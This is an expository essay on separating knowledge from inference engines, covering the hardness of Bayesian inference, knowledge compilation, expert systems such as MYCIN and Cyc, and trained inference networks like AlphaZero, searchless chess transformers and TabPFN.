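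Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation doesn't remove the difficulty. An approximation that must be within 10% of the true value would also solve the puzzle, because it has to be zero when the true value is zero and positive otherwise. A fixed margin, such as 0.01 either way, is easier to achieve when there is no evidence, because a program can simulate the network 10,000 times and count how often something happens. With evidence, the simplest version of this method can use only the simulated cases that match it. If the evidence consists of 40 independent findings that each match half the time, only about one case in a trillion is usable.

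*Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) presents a simulation method that avoids this trouble with rare evidence. The method is fast on networks whose variables depend only weakly on their causes, even though exact inference on such networks is still NP-hard. But its measure of dependence is a product with one factor for each variable. A variable whose probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on its causes, contributes a factor of at least 1.5. With 40 such variables the product is over 11 million, and the guaranteed running time grows with the fourth power of that product. The guarantee therefore helps only if most of the dependencies are very weak, which isn't typical of knowledge worth writing down.

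### What "worst case" leaves open

These are all worst-case results. If NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, as is widely believed, then any method will be slow on some networks. The results don't show that those networks are common or that any of them describes a real hospital or garden.

Suppose five people stand in a line and pass along a yes/no message, and each of the four exchanges reverses it with probability 0.1. What is the chance that the last person has the original message? One way is to list all 16 combinations of exchanges that went right or wrong. It's quicker to go along the line:

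- The second person has the original with probability 0.9.
- The third has it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because a second reversal undoes the first.
- The fourth has it with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.
- The fifth has it with probability 0.756 × 0.9 + 0.244 × 0.1, or about 0.705.

This works because each person hears only from the one before, so a single number sums up everything that happened earlier. *Variable Elimination*, a set of Stanford course notes from the Ermon Group, explains that this method takes about n × k² steps for a chain of n variables with k values each, while listing every combination takes kⁿ.

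For networks in general, the difficulty of exact inference depends on the treewidth. This is roughly one less than the size of the largest group of variables that a calculation must consider together, if it takes the variables in the best order. A chain has a treewidth of 1. The standard exact method's running time grows exponentially with the treewidth but only in proportion to the size of the network, so inference can be easy in a huge network with a low treewidth and impossible in practice in a fairly small one with a high treewidth.

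The order in which variables are summed out greatly affects the amount of computation. Suppose a disease can cause 20 yes/no symptoms, and a doctor wants the overall probability of one of them. A program that first sums out the other 19 symptoms never needs a table with more than four entries. If it sums out the disease first, it links all 20 symptoms in one table with over a million entries. Finding the best order is NP-hard, but simple rules often do well, such as starting with the variable that has the fewest neighbours. A general engine can apply these rules to a new network.

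Even a good order can't make inference fast on every network. Kwisthout and colleagues prove that, assuming certain puzzles take exponential time, no method can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time. They leave open that some other property might make a particular class of networks easy. An engine designed for that class could then be much faster than a general one that didn't use the property. On other networks every engine may be slow, in which case specialising would gain nothing.

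### Preparing a knowledge base for later questions

If people will ask many questions about the same knowledge, it can be worth processing that knowledge first. Knowledge compilation is the study of how to do this. *Compile!* (Marquis, 2015) describes the task as computing f(F, V), where F is fixed, usually the knowledge base, and V varies, usually the question. A compiler turns F into another form, C(F), from which answers are easier to compute. If compiling takes an hour and cuts the time per question from ten seconds to a hundredth of a second, it saves time overall after about 360 questions. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) describes the initial computation as "amortized" over the later questions, the same word that machine-learning researchers use for trained inference networks.

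Marquis's main example is a website where customers configure a car. The program must check whether the company can build a car with the choices made so far. A very simple version shows a possible drawback of compiling. The car has 20 pairs of parts, such as left and right mirrors. Each part is black or white, and the two parts of a pair must be the same color.

| Form of the knowledge | Size | How to check a customer's choices |
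|---|---|---|
| The rules | 40 short clauses | Search for a permitted car, which is easy here but hard for some sets of rules |
| A decision diagram that takes the parts pair by pair | 60 decision points | One sweep through the diagram |
| A decision diagram that takes all the left parts first | About 3.1 million decision points | One sweep through the diagram |
| A list of all permitted cars | About 1 million cars | Look through the list |

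All four forms contain the same knowledge. The larger diagram needs a separate branch for every combination of left parts until it reaches the right parts, whereas the smaller one needs no record of a pair after checking it. The smaller diagram's layout suits these particular rules, and would be less suited to a rule that linked the first left part to the last right part.

Darwiche and Marquis compare more than a dozen compiled forms by size and by the questions that each can answer quickly. Some forms require that parts of a formula joined by "and" share no variables, which lets a program check each part separately. Another condition is that no two alternatives joined by "or" can be true together, which lets a program count the possible cases by adding up the counts for each alternative. Forms that satisfy more conditions can answer more kinds of question quickly, but they are often larger.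 Darwiche and Marquis advise choosing the most compact form that supports the operations an application needs. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) still treats their comparison as the standard reference.

This is a measurable form of the trade-off between general and specialised engines. A general engine can be a short program that works directly from the rules, but it may have to search each time. A compiled form answers with little or no search, but it needs more storage and new work whenever the rules change. Designers also have to choose which questions to prepare for, since a form designed to check one kind of question may not help with another.

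### When compiling cannot help

For some knowledge, no compact compiled form gives fast answers. Darwiche and Marquis attribute this classical result to Selman and Kautz and to Cadoli and Donini. It depends on an assumption that most specialists accept, which is slightly stronger than the usual one about NP-hard problems.

A knowledge base about a party with 50 possible guests illustrates the argument. The host either invites each guest or doesn't. Each condition involves three guests and rules out one of the eight ways of inviting them, such as inviting Ann and Bo without Cy. The knowledge base lists all 156,800 possible conditions and gives each a switch, so that a condition applies only if its switch is on. A question asks whether a particular set of switches can all be on at once, that is, whether any guest list meets all of those conditions.

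Every puzzle of this type with 50 guests is now a question to the same knowledge base, so a compiled form that answered all the questions quickly would solve every such puzzle quickly. The knowledge base grows only as the cube of the number of guests. If compact compiled forms always existed, one modest data structure for each number of guests would therefore solve all the puzzles of that size. These puzzles are NP-hard, so the same would hold for every other puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. NP would then be contained in P/poly, and a hierarchy of complexity classes that researchers believe to be distinct would collapse.

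The time spent compiling makes no difference. Marquis notes that the usual definitions put no limit on it, and even allow a compiled form that no program could compute. They require only that the result not be too large.

An amortized network trained for one body of knowledge is also a compiled form of that knowledge, and one pass through it takes time roughly proportional to its number of weights. For knowledge like the party rules, a network that answered every question correctly in one pass would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the size of the knowledge base. Training on more simulated examples can't change this. For some knowledge, then, removing computational uncertainty would require an impossibly large network, although Bengio and his co-authors describe it as something that further training can remove.

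In the party example, the knowledge is completely regular and all the difficulty lies in the question, so having the knowledge in advance gives an engine no useful head start. Specialising is worthwhile only when the knowledge contains structure that makes later questions easier, as the matching pairs of car parts do.

Amortization can still be useful despite these limits. The result concerns engines that are right about every question, and a network that is right about nearly all the questions people ask can be much smaller. The theorem about fast answers also doesn't apply to a language model that writes out its steps. *Compilability of Abduction*, which proves a similar limit for reasoning from observations to explanations, notes that preprocessing may still be useful. Any procedure must leave some hard cases, and the paper suggests compiling only part of the problem.

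Selman and Kautz's method, which Marquis describes, replaces the knowledge base with two simpler ones, written in a restricted kind of if-then rule that programs can use quickly. The stronger one implies everything the original does and perhaps more, while the weaker one implies only things the original does, and perhaps not all of them. If a statement follows from the weaker version, it also follows from the original. If it doesn't follow from the stronger version, it doesn't follow from the original either. In the remaining cases, the program has to go back to the original and search. A trained network could similarly answer some questions and leave the rest to a slower method, but networks don't usually come with a guarantee about which of their answers can be trusted.

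Compiled knowledge also goes out of date. *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge* (Gogic, Papadimitriou and Sideri, 1998) points out that Selman and Kautz's scheme is static, and studies how to update the compiled versions when the knowledge changes. A trained inference network has the same problem when the world changes, but someone who compiles logical rules still has the original rules to work from.

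### How examples without new facts can teach

Suppose a program simulates a million days from the six numbers about the lawn. The simulated records contain no information about the real garden beyond what those six numbers provide. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about their source. Yet inference networks improve when people train them on simulated examples.

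Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the conflict to an assumption in the standard theories, which define information for an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer already knows anything that follows from known rules. They mention AlphaZero, a program that learned board games only by playing against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so by the standard measures its weights contain hardly any information, even though there are a great many of them and the program plays at a superhuman level.

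Their alternative is to limit the observer's computation. Among all the programs that run within a time limit, choose the one that makes this total as small as possible:

total length = bits needed to write the program + bits needed to describe the data with the program's help

The length of the chosen program is called the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that the limited observer can extract. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer. The same data can have a different epiplexity under a different time limit.

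Finding the best program is impractical, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training. A rough estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. For example, if the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits per symbol to 1 bit over a million symbols, the area is a million bits. For a record of coin flips, the loss would stay at 1 bit and the area would be zero. The area would also be small for a single letter repeated forever, because the network would learn the pattern almost immediately.

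Synthetic data can therefore help by giving a learner the results of computations that it couldn't have done itself in the time available. Multiplying two large primes, for example, is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A simulator also works in the easy direction, from rain to wet grass, while the engine learns the hard direction, from wet grass back to rain. Every simulated day comes with the cause that produced the effect, so the training program never has to solve the inference problem it sets.

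But generating data doesn't always produce something to learn from. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output looks like coin flips to any fast learner without the secret key, so a network trained on it would learn nothing. Finzi and colleagues also note that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, not whether that structure will help with a different task, so a high value for a set of simulated gardens wouldn't show that the engine could handle a hospital.

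Conway's Game of Life, another of their examples, complicates the separation of knowledge from inference. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, which produce patterns that move across the grid and interact. An observer with unlimited computing power can ignore the patterns and apply the rules to every cell, but a limited observer does better by learning the patterns and how they behave. Training data made from such grids would contain no facts beyond the rules, but the procedure a network learned from it would still be full of shortcuts that work only for this game.

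### MYCIN without its medicine

Hand-built systems are easier to examine than trained networks because the programmers decided which component would hold the knowledge. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. Its knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the conclusion followed. The inference engine applied these rules by working backwards, a procedure that was not specific to bacteria. To identify an organism, it found the rules with conclusions about organisms and then tried to establish their conditions from other rules or by asking the doctor.

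William van Melle removed MYCIN's medical rules and kept the rest as EMYCIN, for "essential" or "empty" MYCIN. The engine worked without its original knowledge once other groups wrote new rules for it. The resulting systems included PUFF, which interpreted lung function tests, and SACON, which advised engineers on how to use a structural analysis program.

It is less clear how general the engine was. The tasks were similar: each program gathered evidence about a single case and chose among conclusions that its developers had listed in advance. The rules also went directly from evidence to conclusions. A MYCIN rule might link certain findings to likely organisms, so the engine never had to work backwards from symptoms using knowledge of how infections cause them. The specialists who supplied the rules had already done that inference and put the results in the knowledge base, which is partly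 why a small general engine was enough.

William Clancey found a further problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) discusses a meningitis rule whose conditions include that the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic. The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checked them in the order they were written, so putting age first stopped it from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rules didn't state the reason for this order, which is that young children are very unlikely to be alcoholics. Students therefore couldn't learn the strategy from the rules, and reordering some conditions would have changed how the program conducted a consultation.

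Clancey's later system, NEOMYCIN, put its diagnostic strategy into separate rules that didn't name particular diseases. So a better design could at least partly correct MYCIN's mixing of strategy with facts. But the mixing had gone unnoticed even though anyone could read MYCIN's rules, and it would be much harder to find in a network's weights.

Content can also end up in the engine. Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2000), in *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, give the example of a lunch that consists of a sandwich or a salad, but not both, and water or coke, but not both. Ordinary logic needs four clauses for this. Another formalism, circumscription, considers only the cases in which as little as possible is true, so it needs only two clauses, "sandwich or salad" and "water or coke". The engine's convention supplies the two "not both" conditions. If someone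 moved the shorter knowledge base to an ordinary engine, it would permit a lunch with all four items. To exchange knowledge bases or engines freely, people need to know what each component relies on the other to supply, and nobody writes this down for a trained network.

### Cyc's thousand reasoners

Cyc is the largest attempt to write down common sense by hand. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, wrote with Gary Marcus, proposes that language models and systems like Cyc should work together. It reports that writing Cyc's tens of millions of assertions took about 2,000 person-years. Most of the assertions are general rules of thumb, such as that people love their children. The team needed a very expressive logical language to say anything that English can say. General rules saved a lot of writing. Recording that a moose is not a mouse, and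 the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, would take on the order of a hundred million statements. Instead, the team used the biological classification and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

The team at first looked for one fast, general reasoning method for this language, which Lenat and Marcus now think probably doesn't exist. Cyc instead keeps each assertion in the general language and also stores it in other forms for special-purpose reasoners. It had 20 of these reasoners by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One handles relations such as physical location. A general theorem prover would have to work through a long series of facts about what lies inside what to tell whether Austin is in the Milky Way. The special-purpose reasoner stores all the consequences in advance and looks up the answer. Others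 solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations.

When Cyc is too slow in a new application, its developers show its reasoning steps to human experts and ask how they avoid so much work. The developers often turn the answer into a new reasoner. The Cyc team thus kept what the system knows separate from how it reasons, but had to keep adding knowledge of particular subjects to the part that reasons.

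Storing consequences also makes the knowledge harder to change. If ten places lie one inside another, nine facts describe the arrangement, but a reasoner that stores every consequence has 45. A correction to the middle fact affects 25 of them. Editing the original fact is still easier than editing a network, but the program must then find and update everything derived from it.

Lenat adds in a footnote that more than a million consecutive queries to the general theorem prover had timed out. About a decade before the paper, the team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster. This is striking evidence against relying on a general engine, but it isn't a fair test of one. Cyc called the prover only as a last resort, on questions its special reasoners couldn't answer, and those may have been beyond any method. Inference in Cyc's logical language is also far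 harder than in a Bayesian network with a few dozen variables.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to check these claims. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the reception of Cyc outside its company as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed. Lenat and Marcus don't report a comparison with a system that had the same knowledge but fewer reasoners, so it's hard to tell how many of the 1,100 were necessary.

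When Cyc's developers noticed a kind of question that it answered slowly, they worked out a shortcut and wrote a new reasoner to apply it. Training can find shortcuts without anyone describing them, so we can't use the labour that went into Cyc to estimate how much work a learned engine would take. A trained network might also learn which shortcut suits the knowledge it is given, much as Cyc chooses among its reasoners. It could then work well on many subjects without having a single method that was best for all of them.

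## Inference networks trained only on data generated from known rules

A programmer can write down all the rules of a board game exactly, but working out which move to play is a separate and often hard problem. If a network can learn to play from games that a program generates, its training needs no observations of the world. Statistical problems allow a similar test, because a program can generate random problems from known rules and, for some sets of rules, calculate exact answers to compare with the network's.

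These experiments mainly concern entanglement through shared training data. They also show whether training produces an inference procedure that still works when the knowledge changes, or one that works only with the rules that generated its training examples.

### How AlphaZero learns from the rules

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, began with random weights and the rules of a game. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The chess version has 27.6 million weights and trained on 44 million games against itself.

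Before each move in a training game, the program searches many lines of play from the current position, using the rules to determine each new position. It prefers moves that the network rates highly or that have done well so far, and gives some preference to moves it has rarely tried. When a line reaches a position that the search hasn't evaluated yet, the network estimates the game's result from there, and the program uses the estimate to update its averages for the moves along the line. When the search ends, it plays one of the moves it explored most.

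Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the search then explores them 300, 80 and 20 times. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. It also shifts v towards the actual result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the loss for a position is

loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves a of π(a) × log p(a)

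where π(a) is the share of the search that went to move a and p(a) is the network's probability for it. A better network makes the next search better, which in turn gives the network better targets. This is amortized inference, with the search as the slow method that the network learns to anticipate.

The same training procedure worked for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it produced a separate network for each. The procedure is general and the networks are specialised. If someone changed how a knight moves, AlphaZero's search would follow the new rule immediately, while its network would go on recommending moves suited to the old one. (Its successor, MuZero, has to learn a model of the game as well.)

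### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. Producing the resulting 15.3 billion labelled examples would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The researchers trained networks to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, a network scores each legal move in the current position and picks the best, without examining the replies.

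The table shows ratings from a tournament between these networks and other programs. In the usual rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

| Player | Weights | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 9 million | 2025 | – |
| Medium network | 136 million | 2259 | – |
| Large network | 270 million | 2299 | – |
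| AlphaZero | 27.6 million | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero | Not reported | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 at 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | – | 2711 |

The large network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move in the solution. Only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. But its rating was 412 Elo points below that of the Stockfish setting that produced its labels, which corresponds to scoring about 9% of the points in a match between them.

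The same network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think this label goes beyond the evidence. Online ratings tend to be higher than ordinary tournament ratings, and no one has evaluated such networks in slow games.

The experiment doesn't show that an engine can work without real data. The positions came from human games, and Stockfish's evaluation network learned from an earlier version that used human rules of thumb. Leela's network is better evidence that one can, because it learned from self-play and was 119 points stronger without search than the large network. The comparison isn't exact, since Leela also receives the moves that led to the position.

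*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) provides a closer comparison. Monroe and Chalmers trained a network of 243 million weights on 500 million games that an earlier program had played against itself. Measured relative to the large network's 2299, their network's rating was 2347 when it chose a move in one pass and 2385 when it evaluated the position after each legal move. Generated chess games can therefore replace human ones at this level of play.

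### What search still adds

With 400 simulated lines per move, search raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 points over its value network alone and Leela's by 440. Increasing network size from 9 million to 270 million weights added only 274 points in the same tournament. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested much longer searches with another self-play network. On that paper's rating scale, the program's rating rose from 1658 without search to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. Gains shrank as searches grew longer, but the last tenfold increase still added 137 points.

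Some of the gap comes from small tactical errors and from the lack of a plan. Ruoss and colleagues' network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning, because it gave several winning moves the same top score and could switch between ways of winning. When the top five moves all scored above 99%, they therefore let Stockfish choose among them, so their "searchless" player had some help from search in positions already won.

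The training target might be part of the problem. A network that copies a search learns which moves were worth exploring, which differs slightly from learning which move to play without search. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained a strong Leela network further on games it played against itself without search. After about two thousand training steps, its score on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. In 71% of the puzzles that the original network had failed, the correct move was its second choice. Another version, trained only on puzzles, made the largest gains on puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in play, so puzzle scores are a poor substitute for games when judging an engine's strength.

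The strongest chess programs still combine a network with search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design raised Leela's rating by over 100 points, and that Leela then beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. Leela used the network to guide its search.

### How large the engine has to be

Suppose a program that generates legal chess moves and recognises the end of a game takes 10,000 characters, or 80,000 bits. At 16 bits per weight, Ruoss and colleagues' large network takes about 4.3 billion bits, 54,000 times as many as the program, and AlphaZero's takes about 5,500 times as many. These ratios fit Bengio's claim, illustrated with Go, that the rules can be short while a good inference engine is large.

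But the engine, like compiled knowledge, needs to be large only because it has to be fast. A program that searches can reach the same strength with a smaller network.

The number of weights needed also depends on the design. Monroe and Chalmers' smaller network, with 6 million weights, reached a rating of 2105, above the 2007 they give for Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-weight network. It uses about 1/66 of the computation per move, but it solved fewer puzzles (65.3% against 85.5%). *CHSM8* (2026) rated all three of Ruoss and colleagues' networks again and got 2403, 2584 and 2505 in order of size, so the largest was not the strongest.

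Much of Monroe and Chalmers' saving came from how the network represents the relations between squares. Language models usually treat nearby words as more relevant than distant ones, but a bishop can attack from the opposite corner of the board. A representation that allows for this improved the small network's accuracy at predicting moves by 1.83 percentage points over a simpler one, while doubling the number of weights improved it by about 1.5 points. In effect, the designers built some knowledge of chess into the engine before training.

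Training adds more knowledge of the rules. In Monroe and Chalmers' large network, most of the attention heads (the components that determine which squares influence each other) match the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a bishop, even when that piece is no longer on the board. The rules are therefore present both in the program that generated the games and, less explicitly, in the weights.

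The network also learned facts about chess that follow from the rules but are hard to calculate. In one game, Leela built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break. Monroe and Chalmers' network gave a draw a probability of 76%. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as an easy win for its side, and its evaluation stayed far too high for over a hundred moves before the game was drawn. Like knowledge of the moving patterns in the Game of Life, knowing that this kind of position is a draw is useful for an engine with limited time, and this knowledge is stored in the same weights as the procedure for choosing moves.

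### Chess from an unfamiliar starting position

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how far a chess network's skill extends beyond its training positions. They trained a network of about 270 million weights to choose Stockfish's preferred move, after removing from the training data positions that can arise only after a pawn has become another piece. They then tested it on ordinary chess and two variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start but keeps almost all the rules. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all.

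| Game | Legal moves | Result against deliberately weakened search programs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.92% | Between levels 2 and 3 |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | Between levels 0 and 1 |
| Horde | 95.96% | Below level 0 |

The network's knowledge of how pieces move largely carried over to new positions, but its ability to choose good moves carried over less well. Chess960 requires nearly the same knowledge as ordinary chess, yet the network fell behind opponents it had beaten in ordinary chess. It chose even worse moves in positions with up to 15 white knights, where 90.2% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

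Against people, however, the network was rated about the same in Chess960 (1571 on Lichess) as in ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because people also rely on familiar patterns and openings, whereas Stockfish calculates the same way from any starting position. The network was also much weaker than the best networks of its size, so a stronger one might adapt better.

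A hand-written search isn't automatically general either. Stockfish can't play Horde, because its objective is to checkmate a king, so Mészáros and colleagues had to use Fairy-Stockfish, which supports chess variants. But once a program has the right rules, its search can apply them without any training games. The trained network depends on the kinds of position that usually arise in chess, so it is specialised even more narrowly than to the rules.

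### Training on a new problem every time

The chess networks trained on one set of rules. A prior-data fitted network, which Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2022), instead trains on a different problem at each step. For predicting one column of a table from the others, training works like this:

1. A program draws a random process that could produce a table, such as a set of variables with random causal links between them.
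2. It uses the process to generate some rows and chooses one column as the label.
3. The network receives some rows with their labels and others with the labels hidden.
4. The network gives probabilities for the hidden labels, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probabilities of the correct ones.

The program then discards the process and draws another. Training teaches the network a way of learning from tables, so when it is later given a real table, it predicts the missing labels in one pass with no change to its weights.

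As in Bengio's plan for training an engine on simulations, the best possible output is the posterior predictive, here under the program's recipe for drawing processes. A coin shows why. Suppose each training example is a series of flips from a new coin, whose probability of heads the program draws uniformly between 0 and 1. Consider all the examples that begin with three heads in ten flips. The next flip is heads in (3 + 1) / (10 + 2), or one-third, of them. If the network outputs q for heads in such cases, its average loss in bits is

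−(1/3) × log₂ q − (2/3) × log₂(1 − q)

This is 0.918 at q = 1/3 and 0.989 at q = 0.2, and no value does better than one-third. The same holds for any question x and data D:

average loss of q = average loss of the posterior predictive + average KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the network's probabilities are from the posterior predictive. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree, so reducing the loss brings the network closer to the exact Bayesian answer.

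In a second recipe, half the coins land heads with probability 0.2 and the rest with probability 0.8. After three heads in ten flips, a coin is 256 times as likely to be the first type as the second, and the correct prediction is 0.202, compared with 0.333 under the first recipe. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) trained a network of about 117,000 weights on each recipe and tested both networks on coins from the second. Knowing that only two types of coin exist should save 2.290 bits over 256 flips, and the network trained on those coins saved 2.293.

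Each network can handle a new coin by using its flips as input, but the rules that generated the network's training data are stored in its weights. The two networks therefore give different answers for the same ten flips, and no one can make one behave like the other by editing something in its input.

### TabPFN and real tables

Whether this helps with real data depends on the rules used to generate the training data. TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for tables, uses random causal models, with a preference for simple ones. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Noah Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a version trained on roughly 130 million generated tables. It reports that on classification problems with up to 10,000 rows, this version did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. A later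 release, TabPFN-2.5, extended the range to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

This is probably the strongest evidence that an engine trained on generated data can be useful outside games. None of the training tables contained a fact about medicine or house prices, yet the engine could find patterns in tables about such subjects. This evidence doesn't show that the engine has no knowledge of the world, since its preference for simple causal links is a general assumption about how data arise. People chose that assumption because they expected real tables to fit it.

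If real data don't fit the recipe, more data may not help. Suppose the network that allows only coins with a 0.2 or 0.8 probability of heads meets a nearly fair coin that gives 95 heads in 200 flips. The correct calculation under its recipe favours the 0.2 coin by more than a million to one, so a network closer to its training target will assign more probability to this wrong answer.

Feder and Urbanke measured a similar failure. They trained a network on sequences drawn from an alphabet of 64 symbols, in which each symbol stands for a pair of values and each value changes independently of the other. In the test, they shuffled which symbol stood for which pair and gave the network no indication of the change. After 1,024 symbols, it still lost 2.31 bits per symbol compared with a predictor that had the true probabilities, so it typically gave the next symbol about a fifth of its true probability.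 Exact Bayesian inference with the same mistaken assumption lost 2.30 bits, so approximating it more closely would not have fixed the problem.

TabPFN works without real data, but real data can supply some of what the rules that generate its training data leave out. In *Real-TabPFN* (2025), Anurag Garg and colleagues continued TabPFN's training on a small, carefully chosen collection of real tables, which improved its results on 29 others. This collection worked better than larger, noisier ones. The added training also makes knowledge and inference less separate, because the weights now reflect patterns in particular real tables as well as the rules.

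### Finding structure that the recipe leaves hidden

In a harder test, Feder and Urbanke used 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of abstract coordinates, which we will call one of two colours and one of eight numbers. The next colour depends only on the current colour, and the next number only on the current number. Each sequence uses new probabilities and a new code matching symbols to pairs, so the network must learn which symbols belong together before it can make full use of the pattern. There are 259,459,200 possible codes, not counting those that only rename the colours or numbers, and the exact method adds up the evidence for all of them.

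| Predictor | Extra loss after 1,024 symbols, in bits per symbol |
|---|---|
| Exact method | 0.038 |
| Eight-layer network, 25.8 million weights | 0.040 |
| Exact method that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer network, 0.5 million weights | 0.134 and 0.143 in two runs |

The extra loss is relative to a predictor that has the true probabilities. The small network did no better than a method that ignored the pairs, and training it on four times as many sequences only reduced its gap to the exact method from 0.105 to 0.091 bits. The large network nearly matched the exact method. The two networks differed in training schedule as well as size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size, but the small network's slow improvement suggests that more examples alone wouldn't have closed the gap.

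As in chess, a short description of the problem led to a large engine. The exact method is also a fairly short program, but it is slow because there are so many codes. In the version with a fixed code for 64 symbols, the network learns the code's structure during training, and two layers are enough to come close to the exact answers. What an engine learns about the problem's structure in training therefore affects how large it has to be.

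Besides the code, the networks learned to rely on the probabilities staying constant within a sequence, as they did in all the training data. When Feder and Urbanke changed the probabilities partway through a test sequence, a network adapted about as slowly as an exact Bayesian method that assumes they never change. Changing both parts of the pairs produced a penalty of 0.350 bits at the end of the sequence, compared with a predicted 0.345.

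Other networks learned when evidence about one symbol applies to another. In one recipe, certain symbols are common whichever symbol came before, while a second recipe has no such tendency. When a symbol appeared for the first time, a network trained on the first recipe used what had followed the other symbols to predict the next one, saving 0.793 bits compared with treating all 64 symbols as equally likely. A network trained on the second recipe saved less than 0.0005 bits. Each network's behaviour was right for the recipe it was trained on. Knowledge of what to generalise from is knowledge about a family of problems, and here it had become part of the inference procedure.

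### A shared procedure in 4,051 weights

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, examined the internals of much smaller networks to test whether they used one procedure for several bodies of knowledge. They created three artificial domains, each with its own symbols. Each domain has a cause, which is equally likely to be plus or minus, and two effects, which each match the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the domain. The training program generated the three values, shuffled them, and had the network predict each next symbol.

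With a probability of 0.8, seeing one plus effect makes the odds of a plus cause 4 to 1. Seeing two plus effects makes the odds 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, and seeing two conflicting effects returns them to even. In one domain, the training data had no examples of predicting the cause from both effects. The network would have to make those predictions by applying what it had learned in the other two domains.

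Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 of these networks, each with 4,051 weights, and kept the version from each run that came closest to the exact probabilities. In the missing cases, the networks correctly predicted that the cause should come next, and their predictions moved towards the right value when the effects agreed. Bayes's rule requires giving two effects twice the weight of one, but the networks didn't do this. Their average error in these cases was about ten times their overall error, though still far below that of a random baseline.

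The mechanism explains both the success and the shortfall. Each network averages the representations of the two effects, which gives the direction of the evidence but not its strength. A later step rescales the network's internal values. These values shrink when a second effect is added, so rescaling them gives the evidence more weight. In the domain with missing cases, the values shrank only 67% as much as in the others, so the network underestimated the strength of the evidence.

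Each domain's symbols partly reflected the strength of its causal link, since the representations of plus and minus lay further apart where the effects were more reliable. The step that combines the evidence was the same in all three domains. When Mohammadpour and Franke changed the internal value that represents the evidence, the predictions for the cause and the other effect shifted together, roughly as Bayes's rule requires.

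This is a modest form of separation within one set of weights, and nobody designed it. But the networks can't accept a new domain as input. Someone would have to train representations for its symbols, and changing a reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 would require training or editing the weights. Feder and Urbanke's networks are more general in this respect because they infer each sequence's probabilities from the sequence itself.

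### How varied the training problems must be

A network trained on many problems may learn to solve only those problems. Allan Raventós and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each problem had a hidden list of coefficients w. The network received several inputs x with their outputs, w · x plus noise, and had to predict the output for another input. The researchers drew a fixed number of coefficient lists before training and reused them with new inputs and noise each time.

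The best strategy for these training data is to find which of the fixed lists of coefficients plausibly fit the examples and average over them. This strategy fails on a new list. Ridge regression, a general strategy, estimates the coefficients directly and allows for every list that the original random distribution could produce.

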